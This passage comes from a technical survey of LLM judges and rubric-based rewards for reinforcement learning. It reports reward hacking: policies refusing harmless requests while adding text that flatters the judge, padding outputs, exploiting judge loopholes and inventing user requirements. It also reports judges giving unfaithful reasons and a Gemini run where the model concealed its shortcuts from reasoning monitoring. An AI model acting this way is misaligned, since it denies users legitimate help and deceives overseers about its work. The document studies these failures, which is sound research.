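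A criterion worded as a failure is especially easy to misread. If the criterion is "fails to give accurate information", the judge should mark an accurate answer "false". CoCA explains this case in its instructions to the judge, along with a second in which a concise answer does not meet the criterion "is overly verbose". Gunjal and colleagues' positive wording avoids the problem.

Faults listed in advance may also miss the mistakes a policy actually makes. CoCA addresses a related problem, criteria that don't distinguish between the policy's current answers, by rewriting them during training. At each step, the policy writes four answers without seeing the rubric and four after reading it. If all eight avoid a fault, a model rewrites the criterion to catch subtler cases. If all eight commit the fault, the model rewrites it to penalise only clear cases.

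For the notice, the criterion might be "includes greetings or thanks". Once no summary does this, a stricter version could also penalise a stray "please". If every summary opens and closes with pleasantries, a milder version could penalise only those that devote a whole sentence to them. The weight stays at −1 in both cases.

Making a negative criterion stricter means penalising more answers, and the rewriter can easily get this backwards. Adding "extremely" to "is verbose" sounds stricter but penalises fewer answers. The rewriter's instructions warn against such words. In a check by Qwen3.7-Max of 200 rewritten criteria from each of three datasets, 94% to 98% kept the original intent and 93% to 99% moved in the requested direction. These figures combine positive and negative criteria, so the error rate for negative ones could be higher than they suggest.

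Only about 15% of the rewritten criteria began to distinguish between the policy's answers. Even so, rewards began to vary in 42% to 45% of the groups where every answer had earned the same reward. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, rewriting criteria without CoCA's other components raised the score on the hard part of HealthBench from 41.9% to 46.3%, but lowered the score on LLMEval-Med, a set of Chinese clinical questions, from 49.9% to 48.7%. Zhang and colleagues did not test negative criteria separately.

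### Penalising a change for the worse

A reward can also penalise particular behaviour by the judge. In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) train a judge and an answering model together on questions about images. The judge compares two answers and writes a critique with a verdict. The answering model reads the critique, but not the verdict, and responds with its own assessment of the pair. The judge then reads this response and decides again.

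Each verdict earns 1 point if it matches the human label and loses 1 otherwise. A judge earns an extra 0.5 for correcting a wrong first verdict in its revision and loses an extra 1 for abandoning a right one. If a judge of the notice switched from the correct B to A, its first verdict would earn 1 point and its second would lose 2. The answering model would also lose 2 points if it had picked B itself, since its feedback came before the harmful change. An output in the wrong format loses 1.5 points.

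These rewards slightly bias the judge toward keeping its first verdict. If the judge assigns probability p to that verdict being right, the expected reward is 2p − 1 for keeping it and 1.5 − 3.5p for switching. Switching has the higher expected reward only if p is below about 45%.

Zou and colleagues compare each reward with a running average from earlier batches, whereas GRPO compares judgments within a group. If every revision in a batch is wrong, their rewards can all still fall below the running average, which makes those revisions less likely.

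The method improved preference judgments with models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The main ablations varied other parts of the training, so the value of the extra penalty is unclear. The critiques also receive no score of their own, so a judge that reaches the right verdict while citing a nonexistent fault loses no reward.

### Invented faults

Rewarding a judge for finding faults can encourage it to invent them. In the RM-NLHF experiments, judges wrote long lists of complaints when false alarms weren't penalized, because another guess could raise their score but not lower it. F1 penalizes false alarms by counting every main point the judge raises. Keypoint-F1 counts only the listed key points, so a critique of the notice could add that reply B gives the wrong telephone number, when reply B contains no telephone number, and its score wouldn't drop.

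Invented errors are a serious problem in checking mathematical proofs, because a checker can correctly reject a flawed proof while citing an error that is not there. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a proof checker whose training includes meta-verification, which examines the checker's analysis. An invented error counts against the checker even if its grade for the proof is right. The paper reports that this largely reduced invented errors.

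*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) tests criticism by its effect. A critic comments on an answer, and the model that wrote the answer revises it. Another model then reads the original, the comment and the revision, and scores the comment from 1 to 10. A high score requires that the fault was real, that the revision followed the comment, and that the criticised aspect improved. The comment "add the day" would pass all three tests for reply A but fail the first for reply B.

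Plausible criticism often doesn't lead to better revisions. When Kim and colleagues replaced a small critic with a larger one, another model rated the comments more highly, but the revised answers improved little on average. Training on the combined score worked better, and the resulting 8-billion-parameter critic led to better revisions than a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training. But the critic doesn't choose between answers, so these results don't show that the same reward would make a judge more accurate. The method also relies on a language model to judge whether each fault is real.

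### How much the named fault adds

A critique such as "Reply A never gives the day" contains more information than the label "B is better". To show that this information causes a gain, an experiment has to hold everything else constant. RM-NLHF comes close, since both versions of its judge used the same pairs, labels and training settings, and the critiques added just under two points of accuracy. However, GPT-5-mini read the judge's critiques during training, so the judge also benefited from a stronger model's reading of the human comments.

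EnGRICH's larger gain is harder to trace to the critiques. Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time with the Gemma model. The accuracy figures below are averages of their published scores. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts that came with flawed critiques, as measured by GPT-5.5.

| Version | Average accuracy | Flawed critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 70.3 | 17.1 |
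| No revisions | 69.3 | 19.9 |
| No score for the critique | 68.2 | 25.8 |
| Critique scores and revisions only on pairs with human critiques | 67.4 | 22.1 |
| Rubric writer fixed after imitation | 66.7 | 23.0 |

GRPO with only the preference label scored 67.4%. Adding key points only where human critiques existed did not improve accuracy, and using a rubric writer trained only on those critiques lowered it slightly. The full gain appeared only when the rubric writer kept learning during training, mostly from pairs without critiques. Human critiques may give the rubric writer a useful start, but much of what it learns afterwards comes from labels.

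In the table, scoring the critiques cut the share of flawed ones from 25.8% to 17.1%, the largest difference in that column, while accuracy rose by only about two points. As with R-Align at 8 billion parameters, better reasons did not bring an equally large gain in accuracy.

Two other results suggest that the critiques help. Li and colleagues varied the number of pairs with human critiques from 0 to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 labels, and both accuracy and critique quality rose with each increase. But more critiques also meant more examples from the teacher model, Qwen3.7-Max, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with their combined reward on only the 12,000 pairs that had critiques and reached 65.9%, the same as label-only training on all 60,000. A label-only judge trained on the same 12,000 pairs would show whether the critiques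 made up for the missing data or the extra labels had added little.

Users could supply such feedback without paid annotation. For example, a tenant who replies "Which day?" has identified the fault in reply A. The training data for RM-NLHF already include 12,000 pairs of creative texts labeled by Reddit votes, but a low vote doesn't show why readers disliked a text. Complaints would, but only for faults that users notice. A tenant whose summary gives the wrong date for a water shutoff has no reason to complain until the water goes off.

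The most useful missing comparison would have the same teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, write two sets of key points for the same pairs and in the same format, one from the human critiques and one from the labels alone. If judges trained on the two sets performed equally well, the gain would come from the teacher rather than the critiques. DeCert's judge moved closer to the human reasons without training on human critiques, so a substantial part of the benefit may be available without them.

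## What happens when a policy is trained against the judge

Unlike a test set, whose answers are collected in advance, a policy in training writes its own answers and shifts towards those the judge scores highest. Suppose a judge of summaries is right on 95 out of 100 test pairs, and its five mistakes all involve a summary that opens with a confident heading. During reinforcement learning, the policy occasionally writes such a heading, receives a higher reward and learns to write more of them. After enough steps, most of its summaries may be of the one kind that the judge gets wrong.

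### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means training a policy past the point where a higher reward still brings better answers. It is easiest to see by plotting the judge's average reward and true quality against training steps. Both curves rise at first, but later the reward keeps climbing while quality levels off and then falls. Researchers usually can't measure true quality, so they estimate it with a stronger model, criteria held back from training, or human ratings.

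*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the true score exactly, because a program could grade every answer. The policy started with a true score of 0.731. When trained on the exact grade, it reached 0.871 on average after 150 steps. Another run used a flawed reward that counted only recall, so unnecessary citations were not penalized. That reward ended at 0.974, but the true score fell to 0.692, and the number of citations rose from 6.1 to 7.4. The RM-NLHF judges also padded their lists of complaints when recall was the reward.

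A loophole in the judge does damage only if the policy produces answers that exploit it. In a control experiment in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the judge accepted any solution to a mathematics problem if the result was not in a box. The policy began exploiting this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such solutions. A policy that the researchers had not primed with the pattern wrote only five such solutions in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the loophole.

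Some runs show no over-optimisation. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares a judge's reward with the answer key on all 25,600 answers that a small policy wrote during training. The average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. However, exploits can take much longer than this run to appear.

### How the accuracy tests are built

Training a policy to test each new judge is expensive, so most developers rely on fixed test sets. Four are in common use:

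| Test set | Answers | Source of the label | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | A right and a wrong answer, each in three styles | The wrong answer has a small but decisive fault | 1,327 prompts |
| RewardBench 2 | One good answer and three bad ones | Programs, model votes and manual checks | 1,865 prompts |
| JudgeBench | Two answers by the same model | Objective correctness | 620 pairs |
| PPE | Pairs from Chatbot Arena, and sets of 32 answers by one model | Users' votes, and programs | 16,038 pairs and 2,555 prompts |

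The sizes of RM-Bench and JudgeBench come from *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). RM-Bench pairs every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three hard ones, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. For the landlord's notice, a hard comparison could pair a plain summary that gives the right date with a neatly formatted one that wrongly gives 15 May. According to *FastGuide* (2026), the wrong answers on safety prompts either give unsafe guidance or refuse needlessly. The same paper lists JudgeBench's categories as general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

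*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes about 70% of its prompts from unreleased conversations with real users, so that developers could not have trained on them. Each part of the benchmark identifies good answers differently. For precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u, a program checks the answers. For factual questions, two language models must agree. The Ties part has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

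PPE's voting pairs come from 6,120 people and cover more than 121 languages. Frick, Li and colleagues (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024) built the other half of PPE by having four models each answer the same kind of prompt 32 times and grading the answers with programs. The mistakes are therefore ones the models made themselves, as they would in training, rather than ones a researcher planted.

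### Where scores stand

C2 scored 87.8% on RM-Bench. The larger judge that Wang and colleagues trained with human reasons scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, and the 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 72.6% on PPE's correctness pairs. Judges agree less often with PPE's human votes. Even Gemini 3 Pro matched only 62.7% of them, probably in part because people disagree about which answer is better.

RewardBench 2 results are harder to summarise because papers score the benchmark differently. The best model on Malik and colleagues' 2025 list was an 8-billion-parameter scalar model with 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 79.5%. Lai and colleagues have since reported 92.0% for a 14-billion-parameter judge, but their untrained Qwen3-14B already scored 87.9%, more than any model on the 2025 list. They may have scored the judge on pairs of answers instead of on choosing the best of four. *RM-OPD* (2026) states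 that it splits each choice among four into three pairwise comparisons, while *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) keeps the choice among four but leaves out Ties. The format can change the score considerably. If a judge prefers the good answer to each bad one 94% of the time, and its errors are independent, it picks the good answer out of four only 83% of the time.

### What accuracy predicts

Frick and colleagues trained policies with different reward models and put them on Chatbot Arena, where users compared answers without knowing which model had written them. Among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with a worse policy. They designed PPE to predict policy quality better.

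One of PPE's measures shows over-optimisation without training a policy. The reward model picks the answer it scores highest out of K, and K grows from 1 to 32. A larger set is more likely to contain a right answer, but also a wrong one that the reward model overrates. On coding problems, many reward models picked worse answers as K grew.

RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with the results of choosing the best of several answers, but they are less predictive of results from reinforcement learning with PPO. With PPO, the benefit of a higher score levelled off among reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5. Malik and colleagues also found that a policy can do much worse when its reward model comes from a different model family, so the highest-scoring reward model is not always the right choice.

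The difference makes sense because choosing among answers leaves the answering model unchanged, and its answers resemble those in the test set. Reinforcement learning changes the model until it writes answers that no test set contains. In Liu and Wang's experiments, Rubric-ARM ranked first on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests whether answers stay on topic, yet the policy trained against it with GRPO ended below its starting score. In the R-Align experiments, fidelity to reference reasons predicted policy quality better than accuracy did, but they included only seven judges.

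### The Yale and Meta study

Judges that reason usually do better on these test sets. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Yale and Meta examined whether that advantage holds when a policy is trained against the judge. Their standard throughout was a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort, which scored each answer from 0 to 9.

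The reference judge scored answers for about 164,000 training examples, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the number. The reasoning judges, mainly with 4 and 8 billion, first imitated the reference judge's written reasoning. They then went through GRPO with the reward

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

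where s is the reference score and ŝ the judge's own. If the reference is 7, a judge that says 6 earns 0.99 and one that says 2 earns 0.69. An invalid score earns −1. The GRPO stage mostly taught the judges to finish properly, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

The team then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps, with rewards only from the small judges. During training, the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts, and these scores form the second curve of the plot.

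Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges over-optimised. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their reference scores rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty on the policy.

With the reasoning judges, both curves kept rising. The reference score improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, so the reasoning judges looked successful on the plot.

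The researchers then read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused harmless requests and added text, aimed at the judge, that presented the refusal as required and well handled. For example, it refused to write a 350-word essay on good habits. The reference judge still gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers had rewritten its instructions several times to warn against this pattern.

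So the second curve no longer measured quality. Training against either kind of judge led to reward hacking, but the policy trained against the reasoning judges exploited a weakness that the reference judge also had.

GPT-4.1 had the same weakness. It judges Arena Hard v2 by comparing a model's answers with those of a baseline. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Its answers included text that misstated the user's request by adding requirements, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as genuine. The Qwen policies scored much lower on this benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

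Wang et al. and Lai et al. both used Arena Hard v2 to measure how training with their judges affected a policy. Wang et al. trained for only 90 steps, which makes it less likely that the policy learned an elaborate strategy, but the scores alone cannot rule that out. In the Yale and Meta runs, the sharp rise came after at least 700,000 answers.

The team varied the judge in several ways. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of how closely two raters' scores match, multiplied by 100:

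| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Policy's reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO only | 85.1 | Stays low or falls |
| 4B, reasoning imitated first | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO only | 86.0 | Stays low or falls |
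| 8B, reasoning imitated first | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

A judge's agreement with the reference on fixed answers did not predict how the policy trained against it would turn out. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but training against them led to opposite results. The judge with rubrics agreed with the reference most closely, yet its policy still over-optimised.

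Longer reasoning also helped. An 8-billion-parameter judge that had imitated short reasoning, averaging about 43 tokens, led to worse hacking than one that used 200, and both did worse than the version that used nearly 1,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning and enough reasoning effort. Another possible explanation is that imitation copies the reference judge's blind spots along with its skills, so exploits carry over to the original more easily when the copy is closer. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because, apart from reading a sample, nobody measured the policies' quality independently of language models.

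### Rubric scores that rise while answers worsen

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether explicit criteria are harder to game than an overall score, using medical questions, Qwen3 policies and a reward that adds up weighted criteria. It reports two scores. Coverage measures how well an answer meets HealthBench's own criteria for the question, and is the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness measures whether the answer gets the main decision right, using separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were held back from training.

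For the 4-billion-parameter policy, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became four times as long. The policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters in response to the prompt "My baby has a fever" and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text. Two language models that compared answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained policy, in 66% and 94% of the medical pairs. They preferred the trained policy in writing and dialogue, so the damage does not occur in every domain.

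The paper attributes this failure to the weighted sum. A criterion's contribution to the sum doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet, so a policy can miss the decision that matters and make up the points by giving easy advice. The researchers found this incentive before training anything, by editing the untrained policy's answers to 300 cases and measuring the change in reward. Naming a concrete medical item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation subtracted only 0.9.

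Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the notice example, giving the date (5 points) and telling tenants to store water (2 points) could form one group worth 7. If the policy gives the date in only 10% of its summaries, always mentioning the water adds 2 points per summary when the criteria are summed separately, but an average of 0.7 when they are grouped. If the policy already mentions the water, giving the date adds 7 points instead of 5.

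Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the whole group. These clauses cover faults that no ordinary criterion mentions. Adding a needless high-risk test to an answer raised the original reward by 0.3 points and lowered ProRubric's by 5.8.

With ProRubric, coverage reached 35.0 and appropriateness reached 36.8, which is clearly better than with the weighted sum but still far below the untrained policy's 54.1. Points gained in one group can also still offset points lost in another. Grouping the original criteria word for word, without failure clauses, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and giving one overall mark for the whole list recovered nearly 40%. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing.

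A policy trained only to imitate example answers from the same rubric dataset did surprisingly well. It scored higher on appropriateness than the untrained policy and got 35.1 on HealthBench, compared with 34.7 for ProRubric, but its score on a medical exam fell by almost six points. A language model scored both coverage and appropriateness, so clinicians might see the trade-off differently.

### Generated rubrics that reward a bad answer

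Better arithmetic cannot fix a wrong criterion. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) presents 169 tasks whose questions demand a conclusion that the supplied documents do not support. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no prevention trials. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of evidence meant no effect. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents give no such figure scored 36.

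The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without a hint that anything is unusual.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as highly as possible, honest or not.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one strictly by the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the first answer against a certificate, a list of the claims that the documents permit and rule out.

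A rubric fails if the dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. On 150 tasks, between 8% and 26% of rubrics failed, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 tasks chosen because at least two of three reference models had already failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics written to match the certificates never failed on those 45 tasks, so a sound rubric was possible for every one. Telling the models to guard against unsupported claims did not eliminate the failures.

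These rates are uncertain because they depend on the rubrics sampled and, even more, on the checker. A model may write a different rubric each time, and the figures for the 45 hard tasks use only one rubric per task. With so few tasks, the standard error is about seven points, so the order of the best three models, at 36%, 42% and 42%, could change with new rubrics. When Qin and colleagues changed only the checker in the last step, keeping one model's 45 rubrics, the answers and the scores fixed, the failure rate rose from 33% to 76% with one alternative and to 67% with another.

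The attacking model also reads the rubric, which a policy in training normally does not. The rates therefore reflect the flaws in the judge that a capable attacker can find, and a policy may never write an answer that exploits some of them. But the policy makes hundreds of thousands of attempts, which give it many chances to find them.

### Judges that prefer the AI version

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Meta, September 2026) describes a case where the judge's ordinary preferences were the problem. Meta's researchers removed one section from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. With Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the roles of writer and judge, the judge preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the judge used a rubric written by GPT-5.6, it preferred the replacement every time.

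Meta assumes that the original section is better and reports no blind panel confirming this. The assumption is plausible because the rubrics were long checklists of the paper's claims, so they rewarded a section that retold the whole paper and penalised the expert for deliberately leaving things out. The same preference for coverage made the medical answers worse.

Meta's remedy, called RL-XAR, uses expert texts to correct the rubrics. A model writes rubrics from a general instruction, and a judge uses them to score an expert's text and a model's text. Another model then revises the instruction based on the cases where the expert's text scored lower. On five papers held back for validation, the expert texts went from trailing by an average of 4.2 points to leading by 2.76 at their peak. The new rubrics rewarded selection and economy.

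The rubrics respond to how good the human writing is, which is evidence that they don't just detect human style. The human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for high-quality papers, 0.95 for medium-quality papers and 0.37 for low-quality papers.

The team then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen policy. After the first round, it scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, where 10 is the human level, but its score on the next round's rubrics fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round fixed this, and the policy's lowest score across three sets of rubrics rose from 8.1 before training to 9.6. In story writing, the rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, while the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human texts. Adding a reward computed by a program reduced the average to 20 words without changing the rubric score, so sentence length evidently did not affect the judge's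 scores.

People compared only 38 pairs of texts. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained policy's writing to the untrained policy's 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on stories. The results were clear, but the raters had designed the method, and they did not compare the policy's writing with the expert originals. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) contrasts this sample with the announcement by Meta's Jason Weston that "we've solved the AI slop problem".

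Wikipedia sections improved much less, from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Meta partly blames the judge used in training. In a separate test with the same improved rubrics, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model still ranked AI-written stories and Wikipedia sections above the human ones, while the stronger judges ranked the human texts higher.

### Rubric, judge or benchmark

When a policy scores well but answers badly, researchers can't tell from that result alone which part has failed. To find the cause, they have to change one part and keep the others fixed, as Meta did with the judge and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did with the weighted sum.

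| What fails | Sign of the failure | Remedies | What they cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criterion | A judge that applies the rubric correctly rewards a bad answer | Certificates, expert examples, new criteria during training | A judge that misapplies good criteria |
| The weighted sum | The same criteria, grouped differently, train a better policy | Groups that must hold together, failure clauses | Wrong criteria |
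| The judge | A stronger judge reaches another verdict with the same rubric | A stronger judge, checks by programs, labels for each criterion | Weaknesses that both judges share |
| The benchmark | Readers or held-back criteria contradict the score | Reading the answers, human comparisons, trials with users | Faults that readers do not notice |

A stronger judge would not have helped in the ivermectin case, because Claude Haiku applied the rubric as written. In the Yale and Meta study, rubrics did not stop the policy from exploiting the non-reasoning judge.

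Adding criteria during training helps when the policy develops a fault nobody foresaw. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy and turns the differences into criteria. It improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. But two of the benchmarks behind that figure, AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, use language models as judges. A new criterion also won't help if the policy can get the judge to ignore it.

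Benchmark failures are the hardest to notice because they hide the other failures. Researchers often use a different model for the final evaluation, but GPT-4.1 also overrated answers that a policy had learned to produce by training against a small Qwen judge. That judge had learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, which is an OpenAI model like GPT-4.1, so the judge and GPT-4.1 may share weaknesses. Reading 100 answers revealed problems that two strong judges had missed. C2's policy gains were also measured by a language model's comparisons, whereas E-GenRM's trial measured what shoppers did. To test the judges themselves, researchers could train a policy against each of several judges, using the same prompts, and give the policies to users.

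## Testing whether the intended reasoning was learned

Training a policy against a judge can reveal that the judge's rewards lead to bad answers, but not how the judge reached its verdicts. Developers want a judge to work out what a prompt requires, check both answers against that and decide accordingly. A judge that does so has "internalised" the intended reasoning, a word that covers three separate claims:

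- Writing: the judge writes the intended steps. For the landlord's notice, its critique says that a summary needs the date and that reply A leaves it out.
- Dependence: the verdict depends on those steps. If the judge had found the date only in reply A, it would have leaned towards A.
- Transfer: the judge takes the steps to new cases. It can apply a criterion that never came up in training, or it looks for the date even when nobody tells it to write a rubric.

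### Two judges with the same critique

A judge that prefers reply B because it is longer, then cites the missing date as its reason, scores as well on accuracy and critique matching as one that decides by the date. Low spurious correctness therefore shows that a judge writes good reasons, but it is weak evidence that the judge's verdicts depend on them. High accuracy on pairs where the worse answer has the better style rules out some shortcuts, but it doesn't identify what the judge used instead.

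One judge checks the date and the other favors shorter replies, but their preferences differ only when someone edits the input. Removing the date from reply B makes it both worse and shorter, so the preference for B weakens in the first judge and grows in the second.

Experiments that change the input show that a model's stated reasons can leave out what changed its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to pairs of answers, such as dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, yet GPT-4o never mentioned the dates. On creative writing, the swap changed Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates either. Two open models mentioned the dates about half the time on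 the factual questions, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

These were general models without special training as judges. The required output also listed the choice before the reason, and if the models kept to that order, the reason could not have influenced the choice. The judges in the earlier sections write their critiques first, so the critiques can influence their choices but don't necessarily do so.

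In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) measure whether a judge's explanation changes when a false label appears but the verdict stays the same. If the explanation moves towards the label, the judge is probably fitting its explanation to the label. They found a substantial amount of this.

### Reversing the criterion

A direct way to test whether a judge follows a criterion is to reverse the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, September 2026) did this with 1,000 HealthBench conversations and answers by Gemma and Llama. Mistral-7B rewrote one criterion for each conversation to mean the opposite, and the team checked the rewritten criteria by hand. The judge then assessed the same answer against both the original criterion and the reversed one.

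The verdict changed, as it should have, in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma's answers and 32.2% with Llama's. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general chat model. The team gave it no reinforcement learning or other training as a judge, so the study shows a weakness in an off-the-shelf model and does not directly test judges trained on rubrics.

| Verdicts on the original and the reversed criterion | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
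|---|---|---|
| One "met", one "not met" | 168 | 322 |
| "Met" both times | 8 | 31 |
| "Not met" both times | 824 | 646 |

In nearly all the failures, the judge marked both the criterion and its reversal "not met", and some of those verdicts may be correct. Reply A, for example, gives no date, so it would meet neither the criterion "gives the correct date" nor the reversal "gives a wrong date". Comparing the two criteria might not reveal this problem, because it depends on the reply.

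The share of changed verdicts is also hard to interpret by itself, because a judge that ignored the criterion and tossed a coin would change its verdict half the time, and so would score better than Qwen did. A fairer comparison uses the published counts to calculate how often the two verdicts would differ if they were unrelated. With Gemma's answers, the judge returned "met" 133 times for one version of the criteria and 51 times for the other. Unrelated verdicts would differ in 17.0% of cases, and the observed figure was 16.8%. With Llama's answers, the expected figure is 32.7% and the observed one 32.2%.

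The gap between Gemma and Llama therefore reflects how often the judge marked criteria as "met". Its verdict on a criterion barely predicted its verdict on the opposite criterion, which is stronger evidence of a problem than how rarely its verdicts changed. Incorrectly reversed criteria could still produce the same pattern.

A companion experiment kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. Mistral wrote one answer meant to meet each criterion and one meant to violate it, which gave 493 valid pairs. The judge got both answers right in 37.7% of pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. It accepted 59% of the answers meant to meet the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, so its verdicts depended only weakly on the answer.

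Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, without the answers. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy would be expected even with a sound judge, because most answers fail a demanding criterion. But a judge that tended to reject answers because of a criterion's wording would produce the same pattern.

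### Why good rubrics can still help

These results can be true even though C2 found that good rubrics raise a judge's accuracy and bad ones lower it. C2 measured average accuracy, which can move a lot while most verdicts stay the same. A 25-point gap between good and bad rubrics could arise if the rubric changed only one verdict in four.

The judges and the tasks also differ. C2's judges were trained with reinforcement learning, and the analysis that came with each rubric could bias them towards one answer even if they applied none of the criteria. Reversing a single criterion doesn't indicate which answer is better, so the judge has to detect that "includes" has become "omits" and check the answer again. A rubric can therefore be effective at guiding a judge's choice even when the judge is poor at following its criteria.

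### Separating a real change from chance

Bagaria and colleagues do not report running the judge twice on the same question. The judge chose its words partly at random under their settings, so some verdicts would have changed even if the criterion had stayed the same.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, included this control in a related test. They kept the criteria but reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and then converted the scores back. A judge that follows the wording should reach the same assessment. Each judge also scored everything a second time on the normal scale, which gives the measure

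deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

On a set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave matching scores 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed, and GPT-5.4 did so 81.9% of the time. In repeat runs, Gemma reproduced its own scores 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 86.2%. So although their rates under reversal were similar, reversing the scale lowered Gemma's consistency by 17 points and GPT-5.4's by about four.

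Across seven general-purpose judges and five test sets, 30 of the 35 deficits exceeded two points. On the summaries, six of the seven judges were least affected when scoring whether a summary agreed with its source, and most affected when scoring coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are less affected when they can check a criterion against a text.

A test that reverses the criteria should also include a repeat run with the original criteria for comparison. A judge that follows the rubric should change its verdict far more often after the reversal than on the repeat run.

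### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Testing for dependence becomes more important once a critique earns a reward, because training can change what a model writes without improving what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental case of this at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts in one training run also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's longer report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

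Over the run, the model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to discuss shortcuts less in the first run.

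The 61% measures how often certain terms appeared, not how many shortcuts the model mentioned. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, as the signs of them did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

Similarly, if a judge loses reward for citing a reply's length and gains reward for citing the missing date, it could learn to write about the date while still choosing by length.

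The accident involved a policy in a single small run that was not part of any production model, so it doesn't show that judges do this. The penalty also discouraged the model from mentioning something it was doing anyway, whereas R-Align and similar methods reward a judge for naming a specific fault in an answer. A judge has to look for dates to report reliably that they are missing, but it may not use that finding in its verdict.

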